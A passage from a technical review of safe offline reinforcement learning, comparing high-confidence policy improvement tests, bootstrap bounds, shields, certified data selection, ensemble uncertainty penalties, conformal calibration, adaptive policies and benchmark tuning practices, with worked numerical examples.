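Reusing test data causes a separate problem. If an earlier test result influences the next candidate, the old test data no longer give an unbiased estimate of that candidate's return. Thomas and colleagues still recommended a variant that keeps the old data, because they expected the bound's excessive caution to outweigh the bias. Their low error rates support this expectation, but they have not proved it. The same problem arises when developers try several caution settings and test each resulting policy on the same data.

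### Bootstrap bounds in practice

Strict bounds need so much data that *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) rules them out for fields such as robotics. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, therefore used the bootstrap, taking the fifth percentile of the resampled estimates as the lower bound. They compared three estimators:

- Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which reduces the variance but introduces some bias.
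- A model-based estimator simulates the new policy in a learned model of the environment.
- A doubly robust estimator combines importance weights with learned values.

In Mountain Car and a pendulum task, weighted importance sampling never detected that a learned policy was better than the old one, while the model-based and doubly robust estimators did. In Mountain Car, those two detected an improvement by the fourth round, with 280 test trajectories per round. Importance sampling works worst for the policies that depart most from the recorded behaviour. For policies from an ordinary deep Q-learning algorithm, the bound from weighted importance sampling missed the true return by 49 points on average, compared with 8 for the model-based estimator and 6 for the doubly robust one. For imitation, which stays close to the recorded behaviour, its error was only 29.

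The bounds exceeded the true return in about 5 per cent of runs, as intended, with two slight exceptions. But each rate comes from 40 runs, so 5 per cent is two failures. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, there would still be about a 22 per cent chance of two or fewer failures.

The bootstrap also has no finite-sample guarantee, and it measures only how much an estimate varies from sample to sample. If a learned model makes the same error in every sample, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true return. The more useful estimators in these experiments depend on learned models or values, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

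In one medical study, the test result depended on the choice of estimator. Abdelwahed and colleagues trained a policy on records of 19,418 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The doubly robust lower bound eventually rose above the physicians' average return, but the other two estimators' bounds did not. Nobody knows which result was right, because the policy was never used to treat patients. They also ran the test 20 times on the same data, as they acknowledge, so the 95 per cent confidence level no longer applies.

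They also had to estimate the physicians' action probabilities, which adds another source of error. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (Ek et al., 2023) allows for such errors, including those from unrecorded influences on past decisions, within a range that the user specifies. Its guarantee covers the whole distribution of losses, not just the average.

### Shields built from the dataset

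Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, check individual actions instead of a finished policy. The user marks some states as unsafe, such as holes in a frozen lake, and others as targets. A shield then forbids actions that carry too high a risk of reaching an unsafe state before a target. The method builds it in three steps:

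1. Estimate each transition probability from the data and put an interval of ±√(ln(2/δ_T) / (2n(s,a))) around it. Here δ_T is the accepted probability of error for the whole model, 0.1 in the experiments, divided by the number of transitions.
2. For each action, compute the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the least favourable transition probabilities within the intervals and the best possible choices afterwards.
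3. Permit the action only if this probability is greater than 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.

SPIBB then improves the policy using only permitted actions. It also removes forbidden actions from the baseline, so falling back to it does not reintroduce them.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.9, every permitted action actually leaves a way to reach a target safely with probability at least 1 − θ. This guarantee does not cover the return or limit a policy's total risk, because the shield ignores risks already taken. Suppose one action has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a hole and otherwise changes nothing, while another leads safely to the target. With θ = 0.2 and accurate estimates, the shield permits the risky action, because the safe one remains available if the agent avoids the hole. An agent that always takes the risky action will eventually fall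 in.

The proof also assumes that the user knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and that every state has at least one permitted action. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the program permits those that come closest, and the guarantee no longer applies. This is likely when there is little data. In the frozen lake task, which has 64 squares and four actions, the intervals are still about ±0.22 after 100 visits to a state-action pair, if each action has three possible outcomes.

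Even so, the shield helped most on small datasets. In a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs performed better on average than all the unshielded runs, at every dataset size. Some of this benefit probably came from information about the unsafe states and possible transitions, which SPIBB alone did not have. On small frozen lake datasets, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

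As Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge, the shield still depends on well-calibrated intervals, although these come from counts and not from a neural network.

### Certified selection of safe trajectories

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, apply a test to the training data. In their tasks, each trajectory incurs costs, for instance for entering hazardous areas, and is unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget. A neural network learns from comparisons of short clips which behaviour looks safer, then scores every trajectory. The method selects the highest-scoring trajectories and trains a policy to imitate them.

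To decide how many trajectories to select, the method draws 200 at random and checks only whether each exceeded the budget. It aims to certify, with δ = 0.1, that at most 25 per cent of the selection is unsafe. It first considers the trajectories with the top 15 per cent of scores, which would include about 30 of the 200 checked. If a quarter of the selection were unsafe, four or fewer of those 30 would be unsafe slightly less than 10 per cent of the time. The selection therefore passes if at most four of the 30 are unsafe.

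The method tests progressively larger selections in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad selection only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it reaches, so the chance of certifying any bad selection stays at or below δ however many it tests. This guarantee does not require the network's scores to be accurate. If the scores fail to separate safe trajectories from unsafe ones, the method will usually certify no selection.

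Haroon and Fleming tried this on 15 simulated tasks. The test certified a selection in 4, and in the rest the method used a conservative selection without a certificate. The resulting policies kept their average cost within budget in 12 tasks, compared with 2 for imitation of the full dataset. However, the reward was often lower, falling from 17.5 to 7.2 on one certified navigation task.

The certificate covers only the training data and does not guarantee that the resulting policy is safe. In a swimming task, only 14.5 per cent of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Certified data can still help other learners. A sequence-modelling method that had exceeded the budget on both certified navigation tasks stayed within it in all 36 runs when trained on certified selections from the four tasks. All labels came from the simulators'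 own cost functions, so these results do not show how well the method would work with human judgements.

### Why the learner still matters

The four checks certify different things:

| Check | What it certifies | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence policy improvement | The new policy's expected return | The old policy stays |
| Bootstrap evaluation | The new policy's expected return, approximately | The old policy stays |
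| Shield | That each permitted action leaves a sufficiently safe way to a target | The shield forbids the action |
| Certified selection | The share of unsafe trajectories in the training data | The method uses a conservative selection without a certificate |

A policy can pass a check on average outcomes and fail one on safety, or the reverse. For example, a treatment policy might raise the average recovery rate while giving more patients a dangerous dose. Another policy may follow every safety rule without curing any patients.

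None of these checks helps a learner with poor uncertainty estimates find a better policy. In the earlier example, the uncertainty estimator gave drug C the low uncertainty of a well-known drug, so the learner with a value penalty selected C at every α. High-confidence policy improvement would reject that policy every time, because none of the patients who received C recovered. Physicians would keep prescribing as they did before, which prevents harm but gains nothing, and collecting more test data would not change the outcome.

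A pass is also less trustworthy when the learner is poor. δ limits how often a bad policy passes the test, but the share of passing policies that are bad also depends on how many bad policies the learner proposes. Suppose 99 out of 100 proposals are worse than the old policy and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, while the one good proposal has a 50 per cent chance. About nine in ten of the policies that pass will then be bad. Very bad policies should pass far less often than this. Even so, in a simulated walking task, Haroon and Fleming's test issued a certificate in fewer than 1 per cent of repeated trials, and every certificate was wrong.

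Thomas and colleagues found that with little data, their search tended to produce candidates that looked excellent in training and then failed the test. To address this, they mixed each candidate with the old policy, using cross-validation on the training data to choose the proportions. In Mountain Car, this reduced the number of trajectories needed for an improvement under the strict bound from 900 to 400. The test limits the damage from a bad learner, but an improvement is much more likely to pass it when the learner is already conservative.

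## How wrong learned uncertainty estimates are, and how far they can be repaired

A simulator lets researchers check an uncertainty estimate directly. They can place a simulated robot in any state, have it take an action, and compare the learned model's actual error with the estimate. The results depend on the task, the type of estimate and the source of the test data.

### Six penalties compared with true errors

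*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Lu, Ball and colleagues, compares six penalties from earlier methods. All six can use an ensemble like MOPO's. MOPO's own penalty is the widest range that any network predicts for the next state, and MOReL's is the largest difference between any two networks' best guesses. The ensemble standard deviation combines these ranges and differences, and the ensemble variance is its square. The log-likelihood variance and the leave-one-out divergence depend on the full probability distributions that the networks predict.

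Lu and colleagues ran two tests on D4RL's robots. In the first, they trained a model on one dataset and evaluated it on other datasets for the same robot, which came from different policies. The second test imitates what happens during offline learning, when a policy exploits the model's mistakes:

1. They trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty.
2. They kept the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most, and let them generate trajectories in the model.
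3. They put the simulator in each state along these trajectories, carried out the same action, and measured how far the predicted next state was from the real one.

The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each penalty and the model's squared error. The correlation is 1 if both rank all cases in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. Errors in the penalty's scale do not affect it, so it measures only ranking errors.

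| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest range (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
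| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

When the penalty was the ensemble standard deviation, its correlation with the error fell from 0.82 to 0.61 on HalfCheetah and stayed at 0.79 on Hopper. If penalty and error followed a joint normal distribution, the penalty would put two randomly chosen cases in the wrong order about 19 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.82 and about 28 per cent at 0.61, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

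The last two penalties were close to useless on HalfCheetah. One came from a method for learning from images and the other from an online method with much less data, so a penalty's success in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another.

Lu and colleagues also found that penalties differ in shape. In many cases MOPO's penalty clusters near its highest values, so it barely distinguishes large errors from very large ones. It may then rank errors correctly but misstate the gaps between them, which no single α can correct.

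The better penalties tracked the model's error more closely than distance from the data. They could be low even far from any recorded state, which is correct if the model generalises well there.

Even the second test may make the penalties look better than they are, because Lu and colleagues trained its policies without a penalty. Training with a penalty also pushes a policy toward the places where that penalty is too small.

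### Why errors gather where the policy goes

An uncertainty estimator can have a high rank correlation with the true error and still be disastrously wrong about one state-action pair. Suppose it ranks 1,000 pairs perfectly, except that it ranks the pair with the largest error as the least uncertain. The rank correlation is still 0.994. If that pair's estimated value is also too high, a learner that maximises Q̂ − αu may well choose it.

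Such exceptions are more common along the policy's path than in the data as a whole, because the policy is chosen to maximise the score. Pairs with the highest scores are more likely than others to have an overestimated value and an underestimated uncertainty. This is the optimizer's curse again, but it now affects the penalty as well as the value.

*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh et al., 2023) describes how an ensemble can underestimate its error away from the data. The predictions of two networks drift apart there, but they may also cross, and where they cross their disagreement is zero even if both are badly wrong. An optimiser that reduces the disagreement penalty step by step can get stuck at such a point. Larger ensembles make exact crossings unlikely, but their disagreement can still have low points far from the data. The networks may also share a bias and so agree on the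 same wrong answer.

They saw signs of this when planning how to swing up a pole on a moving cart. With an ensemble penalty, a method that samples random plans eventually found better plans than one that follows the gradient. They suspect the gradient method got stuck in local minima of the ensemble's disagreement.

Their alternative is to use the distance to the nearest recorded point as the uncertainty. Minimising a smoothed version of this distance leads back to the data as the smoothing decreases. The distance also gives a bound on the model's error e at a point x:

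e(x) ≤ e(x_c) + L ‖x − x_c‖

Here x_c is the nearest recorded point and L is a limit on how fast the error can change. L is usually unknown, so Suh and colleagues suggest estimating it from the differences between recorded points, although the error may change faster outside the data than inside. A distance penalty also applies in places where the model generalises correctly, whereas the best penalties in Lu and colleagues' tests sometimes left such places unpenalised.

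### Measurements since 2025

Few recent measurements repeat the hardest part of Lu and colleagues' work. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, report a rank correlation of 0.80 between ensemble disagreement and accumulated prediction error on HalfCheetah. They trained and evaluated the model on the same dataset, so their result is more comparable to the earlier 0.82 than to the 0.61.

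*VIPO* (2025) reports a different check, which tested whether uncertainty estimates rise as they should when there are fewer data. The researchers removed growing portions of a dataset and retrained the models. The estimates from their own method rose steadily, while MOPO's barely changed, probably because MOPO measures the predicted range of outcomes, which reflects their randomness more than the scarcity of data. A measure that does not react to the amount of data can still correlate with model error, as MOPO's did in the table, but it cannot replace a count of the data.

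*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) examines trajectories of the learned policy. The learned value dropped sharply where ensemble disagreement spiked, and the policy gradually moved away from such regions. This shows that the method responds to disagreement, but not that disagreement indicates model error. The method optimises against the worst plausible model, so values fall wherever the models differ, whether or not their predictions are accurate.

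Some researchers are more optimistic. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), citing work from 2022, describes prediction error outside the data as typically highly correlated with this kind of uncertainty. Most of the numbers above are compatible with that. Researchers disagree about whether a correlation that typically holds is good enough when policy optimization favors the cases where it fails.

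Uncertainty estimates can be unreliable even in problems with few states. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three methods of resampling data to obtain confidence intervals for a policy's return. With large samples, the intervals from two of the methods contained the true return about as often as they should in most cases. The third did substantially worse, especially with little data. The best method still requires the behaviour policy to sometimes take every action that the new policy takes.

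### When a penalty turns into a bonus

Some errors come from the way researchers train an ensemble, and those are easier to fix. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found such an error in many methods that use an ensemble of value functions. In these methods, every network learns from the same target, which already contains a penalty:

y = r + γ [ mean of Q_i(s′,a′) − standard deviation of Q_i(s′,a′) ]

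The mean and standard deviation are over the networks i. With independent targets, each network computes its target, y_i = r + γ Q_i(s′,a′), using only its own prediction, and the learner subtracts the standard deviation afterwards.

Sharing may not be the more cautious choice, even though it applies the penalty at every step, because lowering a target in one place can raise a prediction somewhere else. For example, if a straight line passes through two points and the right-hand point moves down, the line rises to the left of the left-hand point. Neural networks can extrapolate in a similar way.

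Suppose the networks disagree by 0.1 about pair A and by 1 about pair B. B's value enters a training target with a discount of γ = 0.9, and the prediction for A rises by 0.5 for each unit that target falls. The penalty on B lowers the target by 0.9, which raises A's value by 0.45. A's own penalty lowers its value by only 0.1, so A gets a net bonus of 0.35.

With independent targets, the learner applies the same calculation to each network's own deviation, then measures the spread of the results. If the deviations at A and B are unrelated, that spread is √(0.1² + 0.45²), or about 0.46. A standard deviation cannot be negative, so A always gets a penalty.

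Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general version for infinitely wide networks. Let ε_i be the part of network i's random starting values that training on the data does not remove. Let C be the matrix of weights with which the logged targets determine the predictions for the next pairs. After many rounds of training, the penalties are

independent targets: √E[ (Bε_i)² ]

shared targets: B √E[ ε_i² ]

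where B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … carries effects back through earlier steps. Squares and roots apply to each entry separately. B can have negative entries, and only the first formula takes the root after multiplying by B, so only the second can produce a negative penalty.

To show that this does not require infinitely wide networks, they simulated linear models on random data, with five trajectories of five steps each. They ran 1,000 simulations and excluded those in which training might diverge. In 221 runs, at least one pair received a bonus instead of a penalty. This counts runs, not pairs, and the data were pure noise, so it does not indicate how often the problem occurs in practice.

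Benchmark results suggest that it matters whether the networks in an ensemble have independent or shared targets. In D4RL's AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must learn to navigate a maze from data on arbitrary runs through it. Using 64 networks with independent targets, Ghasemipour and colleagues scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two tasks in the largest maze, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for implicit Q-learning, the best earlier method in their comparison. Versions with shared targets failed completely on the AntMaze tasks, although their code differed by only two lines.

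The repair is incomplete. On datasets from a narrow range of behaviour, and on robots that fall over easily, Ghasemipour and colleagues sometimes had to add a penalty like the one in conservative Q-learning. They reason that an ensemble learns to predict the values of unseen actions from the actions it has seen, so if the data contain only good actions, it has no examples of bad ones to learn from. Ensembles whose networks share most of their parts to save compute were unreliable on the mazes and failed at most settings.

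Another repair keeps the policy close to the logged actions early in training, then gradually removes this restriction as the networks improve. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021) propose this in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They blame earlier failures on poor uncertainty estimates, which they say ensembles trained on resampled data cannot avoid by themselves. The restriction is needed early because the networks have not yet learned the data well, and a policy can exploit their errors. By the end of training, the method relies on the uncertainty penalty alone, so any remaining ranking errors can still mislead the policy.

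Larger ensembles may help too. Ni, Derman and colleagues found that the average score on 12 robot datasets rose from 65.9 with 5 networks to 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100. They had tuned the other settings for 100 networks, which probably exaggerates the difference. Ghasemipour and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from increasing 4 networks to 64 on similar robots, but they saw a clear gain in the largest maze.

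### Conformal calibration

Split conformal prediction calibrates an estimate on held-out data, and its guarantee requires no assumptions about the network. It has three steps:

1. Set aside n logged cases and train on the rest.
2. Compute the size of the prediction error on each of the n cases.
3. Take the k-th smallest error as the threshold q̂, where k is (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up.

The error on a new case then stays within q̂ with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the case comes from the same source as the n held-out ones. Under that condition, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 errors, so the chance that it is among the k smallest is k/(n + 1). With 999 held-out cases and δ = 0.1, k is 900 and the chance is exactly 90 per cent.

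The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case could equally well have been any of the n + 1. This holds for another logged step but not for a step chosen by a new policy. Suppose the threshold holds for every patient in the earlier example who received drug A or B and fails for every patient who received drug C. Coverage is then 99 per cent on the logged data and zero for a policy that always prescribes C.

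Upadhyay mentions a weighted version that corrects for such shifts. It weights held-out cases much as importance sampling weights trajectories, and it has the same difficulty when there are many steps. For the policy that always prescribes C, only the patients who received C count. If all ten are in the held-out data, the 90 per cent threshold is the largest of their ten errors. Ten cases are too few to give a finite threshold at 95 per cent, which correctly reflects the shortage of data but does not make up for it.

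### What UNIQ's calibration changes

Upadhyay's method, UNIQ, adds unweighted conformal calibration to implicit Q-learning. For each held-out step, it measures how far the learned values V are from satisfying the usual recursion:

|r + γV(s′) − V(s)|

The method takes the 90th percentile of these numbers as q̂ and divides the ensemble's disagreement in every state by q̂. The result sets how cautiously the method learns the value of each state. Because q̂ is the same for every state, dividing by it cannot correct errors in how the states are ranked by uncertainty. Upadhyay therefore calls the step a global rescaling and does not claim a conformal guarantee for individual states.

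The quantity that UNIQ calibrates also differs from the error in the value, because values can nearly satisfy the recursion and still be far from the truth. For example, if V is too high by 100 in every state and γ = 0.99, the expression inside the bars changes by only 1.

A second setting, κ, controls how much of the raw disagreement UNIQ subtracts from its training targets. Upadhyay tested several versions with one training run each, including on data from a hopping robot that was still learning (Hopper medium-replay) and from a walking robot of middling ability (Walker2d medium):

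| Version | Hopper medium-replay | Walker2d medium |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, κ = 0 | 58.1 | 82.5 |
| Calibrated, κ = 0.5 | 47.5 | 77.4 |
| Calibrated, κ = 1 | 13.7 | 77.4 |
| Uncalibrated, κ = 1 | 16.1 | 72.3 |

A larger κ, not removing calibration, explains the drop in hopping score that is Upadhyay's main argument for calibration. The score fell from 59.3 with calibration and κ = 0 to 16.1 without calibration and κ = 1. With calibration and κ = 1, it was only 13.7.

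On three other datasets, calibration at κ = 1 scored 1.0, 7.2 and 5.1 points higher. Differences of this size may be noise, since two calibrated runs with κ = 0 and apparently the same settings differed by 7.8 points on the walking task (74.7 and 82.5).

The scores in these tests also differ greatly from the main results, where UNIQ averages 101.6 over three runs on the same hopping dataset. If the run that scored 59.3 were one of those three, the other two would need to average about 123, which is higher than any score in the paper. The tests must therefore differ from the main experiments in some other way, and their results may not apply there.

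The table shows that κ still had to be chosen after calibration. Setting κ = 1 gave 77.4 on one task and 13.7 on another, even though UNIQ had computed a separate q̂ for each. Neither task benefited from a positive κ, but on a second hopping dataset κ = 1 scored 54.9, compared with 45.4 for κ = 0. For the main results, Upadhyay used κ = 0 on two datasets and κ = 0.5 on the other seven.

### Adapting after deployment instead of penalising

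A large enough penalty treats an untried action as if it were bad. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such an action is only unknown. A policy that remembers what has happened since deployment could try it and stop if it goes badly. They propose that offline learning prepare policies to do this whenever further interaction is possible.

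The idea goes back to *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022). In one example, a robot must leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A picture indicates which one, but the robot has learned to read such pictures from few examples. A policy that looks only at the current state chooses the door it considers most likely to be unlocked. If that door is locked, the state doesn't change, so the policy tries the same door forever. More pessimism doesn't help, but a policy that remembers the failed attempt can try another door.

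Ghosh and colleagues start from the probability P(M|D) of each possible environment M given the data, and look for the policy with the highest average return:

max_π E_{M∼P(M|D)} [ ρ(π,M) ]

In general, the best policy for this objective depends on the history since deployment. A policy based on the current state alone can provably do far worse, however pessimistic it is. Apart from determining the current state, the history matters only because it changes the probabilities of the environments. After each step, each environment's probability is multiplied by the probability of the observed outcome in that environment.

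Ni, Derman and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. A policy with a large uncertainty penalty plays it for all 100 rounds and wins about 50. If every payout rate for the second machine is equally likely, a player who tries it ten times, stays after six or more wins and otherwise returns to the first machine wins about 60 rounds on average. If the second machine never pays, the same strategy wins about 45.

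This approach still depends on the ensemble used in place of P(M|D). Suppose five equally weighted models describe drug C, whose true success rate is zero. Four predict that it works 90 per cent of the time and one predicts 5 per cent. After one failure, the model predicting 5 per cent has 70 per cent of the probability, and after two it has 96 per cent. But if all five predict 90 per cent, each failure is equally unlikely under every model, so their relative probabilities never change. A policy that relies on these probabilities will keep prescribing the drug, so adaptation fails when the models agree without justification, much as a penalty does.

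Ni, Derman and colleagues built a practical version, NEUBAY, with 100 learned models and a policy network with memory. Each simulated trajectory uses a single model throughout, so the policy can learn to identify which one it is in. NEUBAY subtracts no penalty, but it ends a simulated trajectory when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data.

Most trajectories are long, and this takes over part of the penalty's job. The training target after H simulated steps is

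r_1 + γr_2 + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q̂

With γ = 0.99, the possibly inflated estimate Q̂ has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.08 after 256. When Ni, Derman and colleagues lowered the cut-off to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, simulated trajectories shrank to roughly 1 to 10 steps. Scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets because the estimated values were far too high. So NEUBAY also needs a usable uncertainty estimate, although for a different purpose.

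On 12 robot datasets, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, while VIPO, the best cautious method in the comparison, averaged 83.6. In the mazes, NEUBAY was far behind, at 28.8 against 64.9. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. Ni, Derman and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by running the policies in the real simulator.

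With a penalty weight of 0.2, the average score on the 12 robot datasets was 80.4, almost the same as without a penalty, but a weight of 5 lowered it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets, and on one hopping dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

Memory was also less important than the theory suggests. Removing it lowered the average score from 80.1 to 75.8 on these datasets and raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on nine datasets from another collection. In four mazes, however, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. Much of NEUBAY's performance on the robot tasks therefore comes from something other than adaptation, probably the long simulated trajectories.

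An adaptive policy also needs feedback soon enough to act on it. It must be able to recover from its mistakes too, as a robot can by trying another door but a doctor cannot after giving a fatal dose. Ni, Jain and colleagues reply that an adaptive policy can be risk-averse while still learning from what it observes. For safety-critical uses, Ni, Derman and colleagues suggest bringing back the uncertainty penalty.

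## How robustness is measured and what direct comparisons found

Errors in uncertainty estimates matter only if they lead to worse policies. Several groups have compared how well different methods work when the estimates are poor, but the results depend on the measure of performance, the number of datasets and how the researchers chose the caution setting.

### What each measure misses

Suppose a behaviour policy earns 0.60, and three methods each learn from 100 separate datasets that it produced:

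| Method | Returns | Mean | Worst 1 per cent of runs | Runs below the behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 in 99 runs, 0 in one | 0.693 | 0 | 1 per cent |
| B | 0.62 in every run | 0.62 | 0.62 | None |
| C | 0.65 in half, 0.59 in half | 0.62 | 0.59 | 50 per cent |

Mean return, the usual measure, ranks A first even though A occasionally earns nothing. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean return over the worst x per cent of runs, and the 1 per cent CVaR in the fourth column shows A's failure clearly. C looks worst when methods are judged by how often they fall below the behaviour policy, although it never falls short by more than 0.01. With δ = 0.05 and a margin of ζ = 0.02, all three methods, including A, meet the definition of safe policy improvement.

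Estimating CVaR takes many runs. A failure that occurs once in a hundred runs has only a 10 per cent chance of appearing in ten runs, compared with 95 per cent in 300. The runs also need to use different datasets. When Laroche and colleagues trained an ordinary deep Q-learning algorithm repeatedly on a single helicopter dataset, it averaged 1.7, but over many datasets of the same size it averaged −0.5. Nadjahi and colleagues later reported an average of 0.22 over many datasets. D4RL has one fixed dataset per task, so repeated runs on it measure the variation due to training but not the variation between datasets.

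Even a full set of returns is a poor guide to the quality of individual decisions. Fu, Wu and Boulet's *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents* (2022) compared the actions that five policies chose in the same states, ranking the actions by a near-optimal agent's values. On data from a middling HalfCheetah policy, COMBO's action was the best of the five in 41 per cent of states and the worst in 33 per cent, yet COMBO had the highest return of the four offline methods tested. It had the lowest return on two of three walking datasets, which Fu and colleagues attribute to bad actions that end an episode early.

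Another measure is the range of caution settings at which a method still beats the behaviour policy. Since α, ε and N∧ have different units, the ratio between the largest and smallest workable values is easier to compare than the values themselves. A wide range is of limited use if nobody knows where it begins. A method that always copies the data has no such range, because it never beats the behaviour policy, though it never does much worse.

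None of these measures shows whether a method failed because its uncertainty estimates were poor or because it used them badly. Researchers can rule out differences in the estimates by giving two methods the same imperfect ones. But each method has its own caution setting, so the result still depends on how the researchers chose those settings.

### Why tuning by trial overstates safety

Most published scores are for the best of several settings, chosen by running the trained policies in a simulator. In the earlier three-drug example, a value penalty with correct uncertainty estimates earns 0 at α = 0.3, 0.70 at α = 1, and 0.60 at α = 3 and α = 10. Researchers who tried these four settings would report 0.70, but a doctor who had to pick one blindly would earn 0.475 on average. Three of the four settings do worse than the physicians' 0.613.

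Testing all four settings on patients would find the best one, but every patient in the α = 0.3 trial would receive the worthless drug. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also brings back the optimizer's curse, unless the researchers measure the chosen setting again on new episodes.

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, observe that many papers tune this way without stating how many trials they used, so their scores are often not comparable. They propose to fix the range of settings in advance, the same for every dataset, and to count the trials:

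1. Draw settings at random from the range and train a policy with each.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the returns.
3. Take eight of the policies and simulate tuning. After each episode, an algorithm decides which policy to try next, favouring those that look good or that it has rarely tried.
4. Record the true average return of the policy that looks best so far.

Repeating the last two steps 500 times gives a curve of performance against the number of trial episodes. The beginning of the curve shows what a user with very few trials can expect. This is a clear improvement on a single tuned score, but the curve covers only the policy the user would finally choose and leaves out the returns during the trials, when the harm would occur in a hospital.

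Tuning without any online trials requires estimating each policy's return from logged data. *JumpStart* (2026), a large benchmark study discussed below, cites a 2020 experiment in which such estimates often ranked the trained policies correctly. By contrast, *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies chosen by off-policy evaluation typically scored below those chosen by online trials, mainly because the budget allowed enough trials to measure each policy reliably.

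*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports better results for TOReL, a method that selects settings from the logged data alone. An online tuning algorithm needed many trials to match TOReL, and on the Walker2d robot it did not catch up within the number of trials allowed. If this holds more widely, being unable to run trials may be less of an obstacle than it once seemed. However, matching online tuning on average is a weaker result than avoiding policies that are worse than the old policy.

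### Benchmarks that use the behaviour policy as a reference

A D4RL score of 50 may be far above the behaviour policy on one dataset and far below it on another. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, use a different scale:

score = (R − R_random) / (R_data − R_random)

R is the new policy's average return, R_random that of random behaviour, and R_data that of the logged trajectories. A score of 1 therefore matches the behaviour policy. (If the data come from a mixture of good and bad policies, matching their average is not a demanding target.)

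Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, about 200 for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. Tuning often changed which algorithm looked best. On 49 datasets, implicit Q-learning scored lower than batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) with the settings from earlier papers, or the nearest available ones, but higher after thorough tuning.

One of the two summary measures, the interquartile mean, discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, so it leaves out the low-scoring runs that CVaR measures. The other is the average shortfall from a target. Because the target is the return of the logged data, this is close to a measure of safety, though only for tuned policies.

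They also released the score and settings of every policy. Readers can use these to calculate, for example, what share of the settings for conservative Q-learning (CQL) beat the behaviour policy on each dataset. But these data cannot settle the dispute over uncertainty estimates, because none of the ten algorithms explicitly estimates uncertainty.

### The gridworld with 100,000 repetitions

Laroche and colleagues ran the tests with by far the most repetitions. Their gridworld has 25 squares, with the start at the bottom left and a reward of 1 at the top right. A move goes in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time, to one side or the other 20 per cent and backwards 5 per cent. With discounting, the baseline earns 0.4 and the best policy 0.6.

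Each of the 100,000 repetitions generated new datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, trained every method at every setting and computed the returns. The 1 per cent CVaR is therefore the average return over the worst 1,000 runs.

The reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP) subtracts κ/√n(s,a) from each reward. The researchers estimated that the theory calls for a κ of about 100, but of the 21 values they tried between 0.0001 and 100, only 0.003 worked well. The method behaved much like ordinary learning with no caution at 0.002 and below, and its policies avoided the area around the goal at 0.004 and above. The workable values therefore span less than a factor of two, and 0.003 is more than 30,000 times smaller than the theoretical value.

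At κ = 0.003, the two best mean returns came from RaMDP and the variant of SPIBB that may lower the probability of a rarely seen action but never raise it. On small datasets, a few of RaMDP's policies were catastrophic, which pulled its 1 per cent CVaR below the baseline. The SPIBB variant's CVaR stayed above the baseline throughout. The original SPIBB did slightly worse than the variant, and was slightly unsafe with a low threshold and only ten trajectories.

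Ordinary learning, which makes no allowance for uncertainty, beat the baseline policy on average, but more data did not always improve its results. The baseline chooses some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contains state-action pairs with only one or two records, and a lucky outcome in those records can make the learner overestimate the action's value.

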